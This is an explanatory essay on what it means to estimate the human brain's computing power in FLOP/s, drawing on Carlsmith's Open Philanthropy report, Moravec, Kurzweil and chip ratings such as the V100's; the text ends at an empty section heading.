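# What it means to measure the human brain's computing power in floating point operations

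## What does a FLOP/s figure for the brain say, and why do forecasters want one?

The human brain's computing power is often put at about 10^15 floating point operations per second (FLOP/s), or a million billion arithmetic steps per second. Such estimates go back at least to a 1958 book by the mathematician John von Neumann. He multiplied the number of nerve cells by the number of pulses each one receives per second and got about 10^11 bits per second. These estimates now matter mainly to forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI), who use them to guess how much computing hardware it takes to build a machine that can do what people do.

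Published figures vary widely. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a list the AI forecasting group first published in 2015, runs from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, a factor of 10^16. AI Impacts did not review the entries and found some implausible at first sight. NIST's *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, a blog article from the US standards institute, gives the brain "the equivalent of" 10^18 operations per second. When a reader asked in the comments what "equivalent" meant and how anyone had measured it, Advait Madhavan, who wrote the article, replied that the calculations were back-of-the-envelope and gave results between 10^15 and 10^18.

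Carlsmith (2020) made a far more careful attempt for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, consulting more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. The second figure is a million times the first, and Carlsmith cautioned readers against putting much confidence in any of these numbers.

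Some of the spread comes from how little we know about the brain. Carlsmith found nine published estimates that all multiply the number of connections between nerve cells by the rate at which signals cross them. They range from about 10^12 to 10^17, mostly because they use different numbers of connections and different rates. Better measurements would narrow that range.

Better measurements would narrow the rest of the spread much less, because it comes from disagreement about what to estimate. In a 2008 report on whole brain emulation (running a copy of a brain in software), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, working from the same facts, gave 10^15 FLOP/s for a model that follows populations of nerve cells and 10^43 for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. The neuroscientist Henry Markram has likewise put a very detailed brain simulation at 10^18 FLOP/s and a molecular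 one at 4 × 10^29. The disagreement is partly due to missing knowledge, because nobody knows how coarse a model can get before it stops doing what a brain does. In an informal poll at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop, the levels of detail that attendees thought necessary would require anywhere from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s.

A figure of "10^15 FLOP/s" is incomplete without a statement of what it measures. It could be the computing power needed to simulate the brain, an amount that would be enough to do the brain's tasks, the least that would be enough, or a rating like the one given to a computer chip.

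### Floating point operations

A floating point number is written in a form like scientific notation, with a few significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. For example, 2,500 is 2.5 × 10^3 and 0.04 is 4 × 10^-2. To multiply them, a computer multiplies the digits (2.5 × 4 = 10), adds the exponents (3 − 2 = 1) and rewrites the result as 1 × 10^2, or 100. This multiplication is one floating point operation, or FLOP, as is a single addition, subtraction or division. (Real computers use powers of two instead of ten.) The EU AI Act's definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also includes assigning such a number to a variable.

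FLOP/s is a rate, like a car's speed, and FLOP is a total, like the distance the car has driven. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for one day (86,400 seconds) performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 10^20. A machine ten times slower takes ten days to reach the same total. Laws about AI tend to use totals. The AI Act, for instance, sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP of training, which a single machine at 10^15 FLOP/s would need more than 300 years to perform. The common spelling "FLOPS" is ambiguous because some writers use it for the rate and others for the plural of the total.

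Precision, the number of bits (binary digits) the computer uses for each number, also matters. The standard format uses 32 bits and "half precision" uses 16. Using fewer bits makes each number less exact but lets the same chip process more numbers per second.

An AI chip's FLOP/s rating depends heavily on the number format. NVIDIA rates its Rubin processor, in full production in late 2026, at 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, four times the usual brain figure of 10^15. The rating rises to 1.75 × 10^16 with 8-bit numbers and falls to 3.3 × 10^13, about a thirtieth of the brain figure, with the 64-bit numbers that scientists use for simulations. These are all peak rates, marked "up to" in NVIDIA's June 2026 data sheet, and real programs reach less. Comparing a chip with a brain requires choosing a number format, and the 10^15 figure doesn't specify one. Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would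 be adequate for the signals that pass between nerve cells.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches that receive signals (the dendrites) and one long fibre that carries signals away (the axon). The axon splits at its far end and meets other cells at synapses, where a thin gap separates it from the receiving cell.

Pumps in a neuron's outer membrane maintain a voltage between the inside and outside of the cell. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, runs down the axon. At a synapse, the spike can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters. These drift across the gap, bind to receptors on the receiving neuron and nudge its voltage up or down, making it more or less likely to fire. Neurons in a living brain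 usually fire between once every hundred seconds and ten times a second, though the fastest can fire more than a hundred times a second.

The synaptic weight is the expected change in the receiving neuron's voltage when a spike arrives. Suppose that spikes arrive together at three synapses with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 millivolts. In the simplest model, the neuron's voltage rises by their sum, 0.6 millivolts. A computer can calculate this with one addition, which is a floating point operation (FLOP), for each arriving spike. Most published FLOP/s figures for the brain likewise count the spikes that arrive at synapses and assign one or more FLOP to each.

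Recent activity in the two neurons a synapse connects can raise or lower its weight. Some of these changes last far longer than others, and neuroscientists think this plasticity is a large part of learning and memory. Neurons also change how they respond to a given input, and the brain grows new synapses and loses old ones. Brain cells also signal in other ways. Some chemicals spread out and affect whole groups of neurons, some cells exchange current directly through small channels, and glia, which biologists long thought only supported neurons, may contribute too.

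The usual count of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that a sample of four supports an average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. The only other study Goriely could find used the same technique on five elderly women's brains and supports an average of 61 to 73 billion. Lent (2025), who led the group behind that second study, still defended the 86 billion figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* and stressed how difficult it is to do such work on human brains after death. The disagreement hardly matters for a FLOP/s estimate, because 61 and 99 billion differ only by a factor of 1.6 and people in this field argue over factors of a thousand.

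The number of synapses is a bigger problem. Most estimates give each neuron between 1,000 and 10,000 of them, which makes 10^14 to 10^15 in the brain. Synapses are hard to count because they are so small that only an electron microscope shows them, and they begin to decay soon after death. This uncertainty carries over to any estimate that counts events at synapses.

A FLOP/s figure also leaves out memory. If each of 10^14 synaptic weights took up one byte (8 bits), they would fill 100 terabytes. The Rubin chip comfortably exceeds the 10^15 figure in 16-bit arithmetic but has 0.288 terabytes of memory, so it would take about 350 such chips to hold the weights. Carlsmith assumed that memory and the speed of moving data are sufficient, and warned that the FLOP/s estimates therefore don't show which actual computers could match a brain.

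Counting the brain's parts is easier than finding out what they do, which is mostly unknown, and better instruments may not be enough to find out. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter anything they liked. The methods revealed interesting structure in the data but did not explain how the chip processes information. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But Carlsmith noted in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. This is a reason to doubt confident claims about which details of a human brain a computer could safely leave out.

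### Running a system and training it

Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers call these values weights, after the ones in the brain. Running such a system means feeding it an input and computing the output with its current weights. Training it means running it repeatedly on examples and adjusting the weights a little each time until the outputs are good.

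Training a neural network takes far more computation than running it. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image, but training it took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much. On a machine that actually delivered 10^15 FLOP/s, classifying one image would take a hundred-thousandth of a second and training would take nearly three hours. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, played 4.9 million games against itself during training.

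A FLOP/s figure for the brain is an estimate of the computation needed to run an adult brain whose synaptic weights are already in place. By itself, it can't be used to estimate how much computation it would take to find a good set of weights for a machine. Running and learning are harder to separate in a brain than in most AI systems, because synapses keep changing while the brain works, so Carlsmith includes some FLOP/s for learning as well. But the computation for these second-to-second changes is very different from the computation needed to produce a capable system from scratch.

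### Why forecasters look to the brain

Forecasters who want to know when AI will be able to do most human work would like to know how much computation that work takes. No theory gives this figure, but the human brain is one working example. It enables people to do everything they can do, from holding a conversation to reviewing a paper for a scientific journal (one of Carlsmith's test cases), with a finite number of cells. If a given number of FLOP/s is enough to do the brain's part in these tasks, then a machine with that many FLOP/s has, in principle, enough computing power to do that part too.

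In early forecasts, Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, each plotted the growth of computer power, marked the brain's level on the same chart and looked for the year in which the two would meet. The obvious objection is that a thinking machine also needs software, which might be very hard to write. Moravec and Kurzweil both anticipated this objection and offered further arguments against it, but later experience supports it. An IBM supercomputer called Roadrunner passed 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, and nothing like human-level AI came with it.

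Machine learning changed how forecasters use the brain figure. Training turns computation and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand, so the difficulty of creating that software is at least partly a number of FLOP, which forecasters can try to estimate. Because training a system means running it a great many times, the FLOP needed for one run are a natural starting point. Open Philanthropy wanted a brain figure for this reason. Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had suggested some of the arguments that prompted Carlsmith's investigation. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used the results as one input to a forecast of when it would become feasible to train different kinds of AI systems.

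## Which quantities are called the brain's computing power?

When Carlsmith started his investigation, he thought there might be an agreed meaning for the brain's FLOP/s that he hadn't come across. By the end he thought this much less likely. People often describe the brain in these terms but rarely say what they mean, and the possible meanings are so closely related that they are easy to confuse. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the brain's computational power as the number of operations that a typical adult brain performs per unit of time. This definition doesn't pick out a single quantity, because it leaves open what counts as an operation in a brain.

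Carlsmith sorted the meanings into four groups:

- the FLOP/s it takes to do the brain's tasks, by any method at all
- the FLOP/s it takes to do them in a way that resembles the brain's way (a brain-likeness constraint)
- the FLOP/s it takes to do them with a system that some stated process of training or engineering could produce (a findability constraint)
- analogies with manufactured computers, such as a rating like a chip's

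Rating a brain like a chip has its own problems. The other meanings are all based on the tasks brains do. Carlsmith introduced the differences between them with an example about bridges.

### Bricks and bridges

Suppose a builder wants to put a bridge across a river, wonders whether there are enough bricks, and has only one existing bridge to study. If that bridge is made of brick, the builder can count the bricks. If it is made of steel, the builder can try to work out how many bricks would do the same job. Either way, the builder may end up confident that, say, 100,000 bricks are enough. The minimum could still be far lower, because studying one bridge doesn't show the fewest bricks a bridge needs.

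A budget of FLOP/s is sufficient if, given the right software, it is enough to match the brain's performance on its tasks. The minimum budget is the smallest sufficient one. Any larger budget is also sufficient, so someone who thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is enough and someone who thinks 10^18 is enough contradict each other only if they give those figures for the minimum.

The phrase "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" is incomplete because it leaves open what kind of equivalence is meant. Carlsmith thinks that asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge is badly posed for the same reason. Bricks can make a bridge, but the answer could be the number that weighs as much as the steel or the number needed to carry the same lorries.

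Carlsmith mainly estimates how large a budget would be sufficient. He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do the job, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the job requires more than 10^21, which means that 10^21 has a more than 90% chance of being enough. These figures give probable upper limits on the minimum budget but no lower limit, so both would be consistent with a minimum of 10^10 FLOP/s.

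### By any method

Carlsmith treats a task as a specified relationship between inputs and outputs. One of his examples is reading a new set of problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, and producing answers within six hours that would earn a perfect score. Whether a machine that did this would be conscious is a separate question, as is whether a copy of someone's brain would be the same person. If a task also needs a body, he counts only the brain's part.

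The budget has to be large enough for any one of these tasks, but not necessarily for all of them at once. If Einstein's physics takes *x* FLOP/s and Toni Morrison's novels take *y*, the budget must be at least the larger of *x* and *y*, but it needn't reach *x* + *y*.

This concept is hard to apply because a working example can't show the fewest operations a task needs, only a number that is enough. For example, a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one after another uses 999,999 additions, which shows that about a million operations are enough. But the sum of the first *n* whole numbers is *n*(*n* + 1)/2, so one addition, one multiplication and one division give the same answer, 500,000,500,000. To know the brain's minimum budget, we would have to know how much shortcuts of this kind could reduce the operations needed for everything the brain does. Carlsmith compared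 this to asking how many FLOP/s superintelligent aliens would use, and didn't pursue the question.

The minimum also depends on how much memory the machine has. There are only 256 × 256 = 65,536 ways to multiply two 8-bit numbers, so a computer can store all the products in a table and look them up instead of multiplying. In principle, a machine could also store a brain's response to every possible sequence of inputs. It would then need almost no arithmetic, and the minimum would be close to zero FLOP/s.

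Nobody could build this look-up table. Even if each input were a single picture of 20 by 20 dots, each black or white, the table would need 2^400 entries, or about 10^120, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Engineers do routinely use smaller tables, which save arithmetic but use more memory. A minimum number of FLOP/s is therefore defined only for a given amount of memory. Carlsmith assumed enough memory to keep the arithmetic going, but not an unrealistic abundance. In an endnote on Open Philanthropy's page, he accepted that milder trade-offs might still complicate talk of a minimum, and said he hadn't looked into this much.

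In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the brain might be a better guide to the minimum than all this suggests. A computing budget that is enough for every task has to be enough for the most demanding one. The brain can do so many tasks on so many inputs that, for at least one task and some inputs, its method probably comes within a factor of ten or a hundred of the most efficient possible and uses a large share of the brain's resources. That task alone would keep the minimum high, even if all the others could be done with far less computation.

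Christiano's analogy was a computer from the 1960s. Many of its methods, such as those for sorting a list, were probably close to the best possible. He also mentioned the problem of determining whether a logical formula with *n* yes-or-no variables can be true. The crude method tries all 2^*n* combinations. Cleverer methods are far faster on many formulas, but most computer scientists think none is much faster on all of them.

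Carlsmith didn't investigate this argument. It seems to merit some weight for everything a brain could do, but it requires a very wide set of tasks, probably including some that nobody would want a machine to do. A forecaster who wants to know when AI could write software or run a company has a narrower set in mind. With fewer tasks, the brain is less likely to be close to the best possible at at least one of them.

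By contrast, Eric Jonas, of the microprocessor experiment, suggested in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eric Jonas September 17 2019* that a piece of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, might have several orders of magnitude more computing capacity than its task needs. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020* describes one way this could happen. Marblestone, then at Google DeepMind, thought the brain might need all its neurons and synapses to learn, but that a computer might be able to approximate the finished result with much less computation. If so, the minimum computation needed to match a brain that has finished learning could be far below the minimum for one that still has to learn new skills, so anyone estimating the computation needed for "the brain's tasks" has to say whether learning is one of them.

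### In the brain's way

A brain-likeness constraint excludes systems that do the tasks by methods too unlike the brain's. For example, a program with one unit for each neuron might pass, but a compact formula that happened to give the same answers would not. The constraint makes facts about neurons directly relevant to the estimate and undiscovered shortcuts less important, but it is hard to decide which resemblances to the brain should count.

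Requiring a program to be "a simulation of the brain" leaves open how closely it must copy the brain. Presumably it needn't include single molecules. But a program could copy only the brain's division of work between two hemispheres and do everything inside each half in the most efficient way possible, however unlike a brain. If this counts as a simulation, the requirement excludes almost nothing, and the number of operations again depends on unknown shortcuts. If it doesn't, someone has to choose a required level of detail between hemispheres and molecules.

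One could list the features to copy, such as neuron-like units, the brain's wiring, all-or-nothing spikes and realistic firing rates, and leave out the channels in the cell membrane. Carlsmith objects that this choice of features looks arbitrary.

A more principled idea is to copy the brain's algorithm and ignore the hardware. It draws on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the steps it takes to solve it, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. Carlsmith replied that even a simple chip has several levels of algorithm. He imagined someone playing the video game Donkey Kong on a 6502, the chip that Jonas and Kording studied. A machine that played "the way the 6502 does it" might have to imitate every transistor, or only the logic gates (small circuits made of a few transistors), or only the chip's overall layout, with a different circuit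 for addition. All of these describe the same chip accurately, but they would take different amounts of computation to copy.

Always choosing the lowest level doesn't help much, because it isn't clear where the lowest level of a brain's algorithm lies. The rule also gives strange results for computers. A graphics chip that performs 10^14 FLOP/s would get a far higher figure if we counted the arithmetic needed to simulate its transistors.

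Nick Beckstead, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, suggested a stricter test. Every state that the program passes through must correspond to a state of the brain, and every step from one state to the next must mirror a step in the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom had written down a similar idea, which Open Philanthropy's endnotes quote. They describe a system by its state *x* at time *t*, its inputs *I* and its outputs *O*:

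*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) and *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A system's rule *f* gives its next state from its current state and input, and its rule *g* gives its output from its state. A second system simulates the first if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if it also follows the same rule *f*, apart from a relabelling of the states. The formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the same output as a program that adds the numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time, but it doesn't emulate that program, because it doesn't compute the running totals.

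Beckstead's test excludes the trick with the hemispheres, but someone must still choose the tolerance and decide what belongs in the state, which might be the voltage of each neuron or the position of each molecule. Taken strictly, Sandberg and Bostrom's definition makes simulating a brain impossible, because the brain is chaotic and tiny errors grow. They suggested accepting any error smaller than the brain's own random noise. Carlsmith thought something close to Beckstead's test might work, but he worried that the result would depend on which operations one treats as basic.

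He knew of no criterion that gives a single FLOP/s figure without an arbitrary choice. Two of the experts he consulted doubted that the brain has one correct description. Rosa Cao told Open Philanthropy that no description of the brain's computations is privileged, and that the details a model needs depend on which behaviour it should reproduce and how accurately. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large models of the brain, took much the same view. If they are right, Sandberg and Bostrom's figures of 10^15 and 10^43 FLOP/s could both be correct, each for its own level of detail.

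Carlsmith nevertheless gave probabilities for one type of model, which he admitted was somewhat arbitrary and loosely specified. The model must match the brain's task-performance and have a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse. These must play roughly the same role in performing the tasks as the neurons and synapses do in the brain. This last condition excludes models that perform the tasks in some super-efficient way outside these units and connections. The running totals here are sums of his rough probabilities.

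| Least FLOP/s that would run the model | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | 15% | 15% |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | 30% | 45% |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 30% | 75% |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | 20% | 95% |
| Above 10^21 | 5% | 100% |

Carlsmith's median of about 10^15 FLOP/s is for this model. It is not his estimate of the minimum budget or a figure "equivalent" to the brain. His probabilities up to 10^15 add up to only 45%, while his main conclusion was that 10^15 is more likely than not enough. The two are compatible because the main conclusion allows any software, and some software may need less computation than a model that has to represent every synapse. Carlsmith thought it very plausible that modelling every neuron and synapse is overkill. He also warned that his probabilities had kept shifting even in the final stages of the project.

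### With a system that someone could find

Sufficient computing power is useful to an engineer only if the right software can be found. A findability constraint therefore limits the candidates to systems that a stated process could produce. This includes an image classifier that engineers can train with today's methods, but not a brilliant program that nobody will ever think of. The figure still covers only the computation needed to run the finished system, and the computation spent on finding it is a separate quantity.

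The answer depends heavily on the process. Evolution did find a brain, but it is hard to define a search "like evolution" precisely, and Carlsmith noted that the idea is so foreign to neuroscience that it is difficult to ask neuroscientists about it. Present training methods are easier to describe, but they keep improving, so a figure based on them needs a date. A figure based on what future engineers could find requires predicting which research programmes will succeed and with what data. Carlsmith preferred to ask how many FLOP/s the first human-built systems to do these tasks will actually use, because that bears most directly on when AI will arrive. He considered existing AI software better evidence about that quantity than the brain's mechanisms.

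The findable figure can be far larger than the minimum. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power then available. He also thought that the computers of 1976 could achieve it if someone programmed them well enough. Both views could be right, because the minimum budget could be one 1976 computer while a system that the methods of 1976 could find might need more than a billion times as much. Those methods might also have found no such system at any size, in which case there would be no findable figure.

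Neither constraint can lower the minimum, because each only removes candidates. The brain-like figure could be higher or lower than the findable one, since engineers may find a method that needs much less computation than the brain's, or only one that needs much more.

### Recognising a face

Suppose the task is to recognise faces in clear photographs at ten photographs a second. We base the findable figure on what engineers could train in 2020. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, used EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that needs about 10^9 FLOP to sort one image into one of 1,000 categories. At ten images a second, which is about as fast as people recognise them, it needs about 10^10 FLOP/s. The categories aren't people's names, but we assume that a face recogniser of the same size could do the task.

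The brain-like figure is for a model with a unit for every neuron in the visual cortex, the region that handles signals from the eyes. Carlsmith estimates that this region holds between 1% and 10% of the brain's neurons. If a model of the whole brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s and the computation required is proportional to the number of neurons, a model of the visual cortex takes 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

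If any method is allowed, the minimum is at most 10^10, because the trained network already does the task with 10^10. Nobody knows how much lower the minimum is. Suppose a perfect programmer could do the task with 10^7.

Three people could accept all these facts and assumptions and still put the computing power for recognising faces at 10^7, 10^10 and 10^13 FLOP/s, because they are answering different questions. Further measurements of the brain would not remove this millionfold difference.

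The task has to stay the same throughout, which is hard to ensure. People also recognise faces in bad light and at odd angles, while the image classifiers of 2020 failed on some pictures that people find easy. Carlsmith guessed that EfficientNet-B2 might need 10 to 1,000 times as many FLOP/s to match people fully, and called his numbers "very made-up". At a factor of 1,000, the findable figure rises to 10^13 FLOP/s, the lower end of the brain-like figure. The visual cortex also helps to guide movement and predict what comes next, so a model of all of it includes computation unrelated to faces.

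### What Moravec and Kurzweil meant

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) rated people, animals and machines by the speed and memory of the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic their behaviour. The computer could use any method, but because memory counted as well as speed, a giant look-up table would not rate as small just because it avoided arithmetic. He estimated the brain at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 10^14 instructions per second, and 100 million megabytes of memory.

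Moravec had in mind very efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of groups of about a thousand neurons, not a copy of the neurons themselves. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he calculated that his figure allows each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, which he said was probably too little to simulate a real one.

Sandberg challenged Moravec's figure in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a collection of readers' comments with Moravec's replies. He counted 10^16 signals a second passing between small columns of neurons in the cortex and allowed one instruction for each, which gave 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times as high. Moravec replied that counting such events isn't very useful, because the same amount of switching can produce very different amounts of useful computation.

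Moravec's evidence fits his definition less well. He started from the number of instructions that existing robot vision programs used to detect edges and motion, and scaled that number up to the size of the brain. The result is at best an amount of computing power that would be enough for the job. It can't establish the smallest possible computer, because more efficient programs might exist.

Kurzweil is harder to classify. His 2005 book, which Open Philanthropy's endnotes quote, says that when two methods achieve the same result, the one that uses more computation should be counted as using only as much as the other. This suggests task-performance by any method, as do his estimates of 10^14 and 10^15 calculations per second, which he scaled up from software that performs the functions of particular brain regions. But the same book gives an upper bound of 10^19 calculations per second for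 a simulation at the level of someone's personality, with 1,000 calculations for each spike that arrives at a synapse. This estimate is closer to a brain-likeness constraint.

The Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, distinguished Kurzweil's estimates from Moravec's differently. It took Kurzweil to assume that we will have to copy real brains at the level of neurons, and Moravec to assume that we can find easier ways to do much of what the brain does. Carlsmith thought it was not entirely clear which concept either man had in mind, though he found some support for task-performance with no constraint. That support is strong for Moravec, who stated the definition and defended it against Sandberg. Kurzweil seems to have used at least two meanings, so each of his figures has to be checked to see which one applies.

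## Can the brain be rated in FLOP/s as a chip is?

AI chips come with a FLOP/s rating, and many people who ask for the brain's FLOP/s seem to want the same kind of number, one that describes the brain as hardware regardless of what it is doing. This is the last of Carlsmith's four groups of meanings.

### Where a chip's rating comes from

Take the V100, an older NVIDIA graphics chip that Carlsmith uses as an example. Larkin (2018), in *NVIDIA Volta Architecture*, a set of slides from the chip's maker, lists 5,120 general-purpose arithmetic units. At each tick of the chip's clock, each unit can multiply two 32-bit numbers and add a third, which counts as two FLOP. Forrest, in *Nvidia Details Volta GV100 GPU, Tesla V100 Accelerator*, reported a clock speed of 1.455 × 10^9 ticks a second. This gives

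5,120 × 2 × 1.455 × 10^9 ≈ 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

The chip also has 640 "tensor cores", which do nothing but multiply and add small grids of numbers (matrices), mostly in 16 bits. Each one performs 128 FLOP per tick, so together they reach

640 × 128 × 1.455 × 10^9 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

NVIDIA's data sheet lists slightly higher figures for one version of the chip, 1.57 × 10^13 FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers and 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the tensor cores.

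A chip's FLOP/s rating is the highest rate at which it could perform a defined operation at a stated precision, and nobody has to run a program to get it. The figure people usually quote for the V100, 10^14 FLOP/s, applies only to matrix arithmetic in the tensor cores. Programs that need other operations run them at a lower rate.

Programs also fall short of the peak, by widely varying amounts. TOP500 (2026), a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists each machine's theoretical peak, based on its advertised clock speed, next to the rate it achieved on a test. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) puts the peak of LineShine, a Chinese machine, at 2.736 × 10^18 FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers. LineShine reached 80% of this on the test that decides the ranking, solving a huge system of linear equations. On another test, which moves more data and is closer to practical scientific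 programs, it reached 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 0.8% of its peak. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives the same two scores for the November list.

Which machine is faster also depends on the test. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, is slower than LineShine on the ranking test, which involves solving equations in 64-bit arithmetic. But El Capitan is faster on a test that allows numbers with fewer bits, at 1.67 × 10^19 FLOP/s to LineShine's 7.9 × 10^18, according to TOP500. Japan's Fugaku has a quarter of El Capitan's speed on the ranking test but almost matches it on the test that moves more data.

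### What would correspond in a brain

A rating needs a defined operation, and it isn't obvious what that would be in a brain. Carlsmith points out that "operation" has no general meaning. It is any step from inputs to outputs that someone treats as basic in an analysis. Channels in the membranes of neurons open and close far more often than spikes arrive at synapses, so counting channel openings gives a higher figure than counting spikes, and anyone who prefers to count spikes needs a reason. The philosopher Paul Thagard counted proteins, and in 2002 arrived at 10^21 calculations per second.

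One reason is that arriving spikes cause something like addition in the receiving neuron. But Carlsmith thinks that other important processes in the brain may not correspond to any single step of arithmetic, and that reproducing one of them may take several FLOP. Someone who includes those FLOP in the count is estimating how much computing a simulation would need, rather than counting arithmetic that takes place in the brain.

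The precision of the brain's operations is also unclear. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 possible values, which a chip's designers choose. A neuron's voltage varies continuously, and noise limits how finely the cell can distinguish values. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar observed in 1998 that a single wire can add two 8-bit numbers if electric currents represent them, because currents that meet in a wire add up. A digital chip needs a circuit for the same sum. It is hard to say how many operations the wire performs, or at how many bits, without knowing what it is used for and how noisy the currents are.

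A chip's maximum FLOP/s depends on its clock speed, and a brain has no clock. If all neurons fired a hundred times a second, as the fastest can, 10^14 synapses would receive 10^16 spikes per second, which one could call the brain's peak. At an average of one spike per second, they would receive 10^14. Most published estimates use an assumed average firing rate, so they are more like a supercomputer's measured speed on a test than its theoretical peak. The peak may not mean much for a brain, since a brain whose neurons all fired at full speed would not be doing anything useful.

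Finally, a chip's owner can choose which program it runs. All 640 tensor cores of a V100 can work on recognising images and later on translating Finnish, as long as the program consists of matrix multiplications. People can't switch the neurons that process sight to doing long multiplication.

### Which way the simulation runs

Suppose someone takes 500 seconds to multiply two ten-digit numbers with pen and paper. If we rate this person's brain by the arithmetic it completes, it performs 0.002 operations per second. Simulating the same brain may take 10^15 FLOP/s, which is 5 × 10^17 times as high.

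The low figure is how fast a brain can do arithmetic, and the high figure is how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a brain, so neither is simply "the brain's FLOP/s".

There is no fixed conversion rate between brains and chips, so a figure for one in terms of the other needs a stated direction. With ordinary units, the rates in the two directions multiply to 1, as when a mile is 1.609 kilometres and a kilometre is 0.621 miles. If it takes 10^15 FLOP/s to simulate a brain and a V100 delivers 1.2 × 10^14, then about eight V100s could simulate one brain. But it would take 6 × 10^16 people with pens to keep up with one V100, and these two numbers multiply to about 5 × 10^17. The comparison is a little unfair to people, because ten-digit numbers are more precise than 16-bit ones, but even if people worked a hundred times faster with shorter numbers, the product would be nowhere near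 1.

The same thing happens between two computers. Michael Steil and some collaborators adapted a program that simulates the 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s, transistor by transistor. The real chip ticks about a million times a second. The simulated chip ticked about a thousand times a second on a computer with a clock of about a billion ticks a second, so each simulated tick took about a million of the computer's. Running the simulation at the original speed would take a thousand such computers, but nobody would conclude that a 6502 is as powerful as a thousand modern computers. Carlsmith, who cites this case, notes that other simulations may be more efficient. One that reproduces only the chip's instructions, not its transistors, needs far less computation.

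### Counting transistors

Someone who had no idea how a V100 works might try to rate it by counting its smallest moving parts, so to speak. According to Forrest, the chip has 21.1 billion transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Each has a chance to switch at every tick, which makes

2.11 × 10^10 × 1.455 × 10^9 ≈ 3 × 10^19

chances per second. If we allow one FLOP for each, the V100 comes out at 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 250,000 times its rating. Carlsmith does the same sum with rounder numbers and gets a factor of 200,000.

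Someone who knows the chip can easily explain the excess. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers needs a few thousand transistors, which together perform one FLOP. Most of the other transistors store data, move it around or belong to circuits for other work, and many don't switch at a given tick. Carlsmith couldn't see how anyone without this knowledge would get from 2 × 10^19 to 10^14. He took the example as a warning that estimates based on counts of synapses and spikes could easily be far too high.

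There is no reason to expect the example's ratio of 250,000 to hold in a brain, though, so we can't use it to correct an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s to 4 × 10^9. The usual brain estimates count spikes that actually occur, while the transistor figure counts every opportunity to switch. A neuron also has working parts, such as ion channels, so it may be more like a circuit than a single transistor. Carlsmith accepts that an estimate could be too low for this reason, if a model built only from the parts counted couldn't do the brain's tasks.

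In discussions with Open Philanthropy, Christiano proposed a test for any definition of a system's FLOP/s. When applied to a chip that actually performs FLOP, the definition should count each FLOP once, giving about 10^14 FLOP/s for a V100. A transistor count fails this test. Christiano suspected that "the description you would give if you really understood the system" would also fail, because a full description would plausibly go down to transistors or logic gates.

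A definition can also give too low a figure. The minimum budget does this whenever a chip runs a wasteful program, such as one that adds a million numbers one at a time when a short formula would give the same sum.

### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

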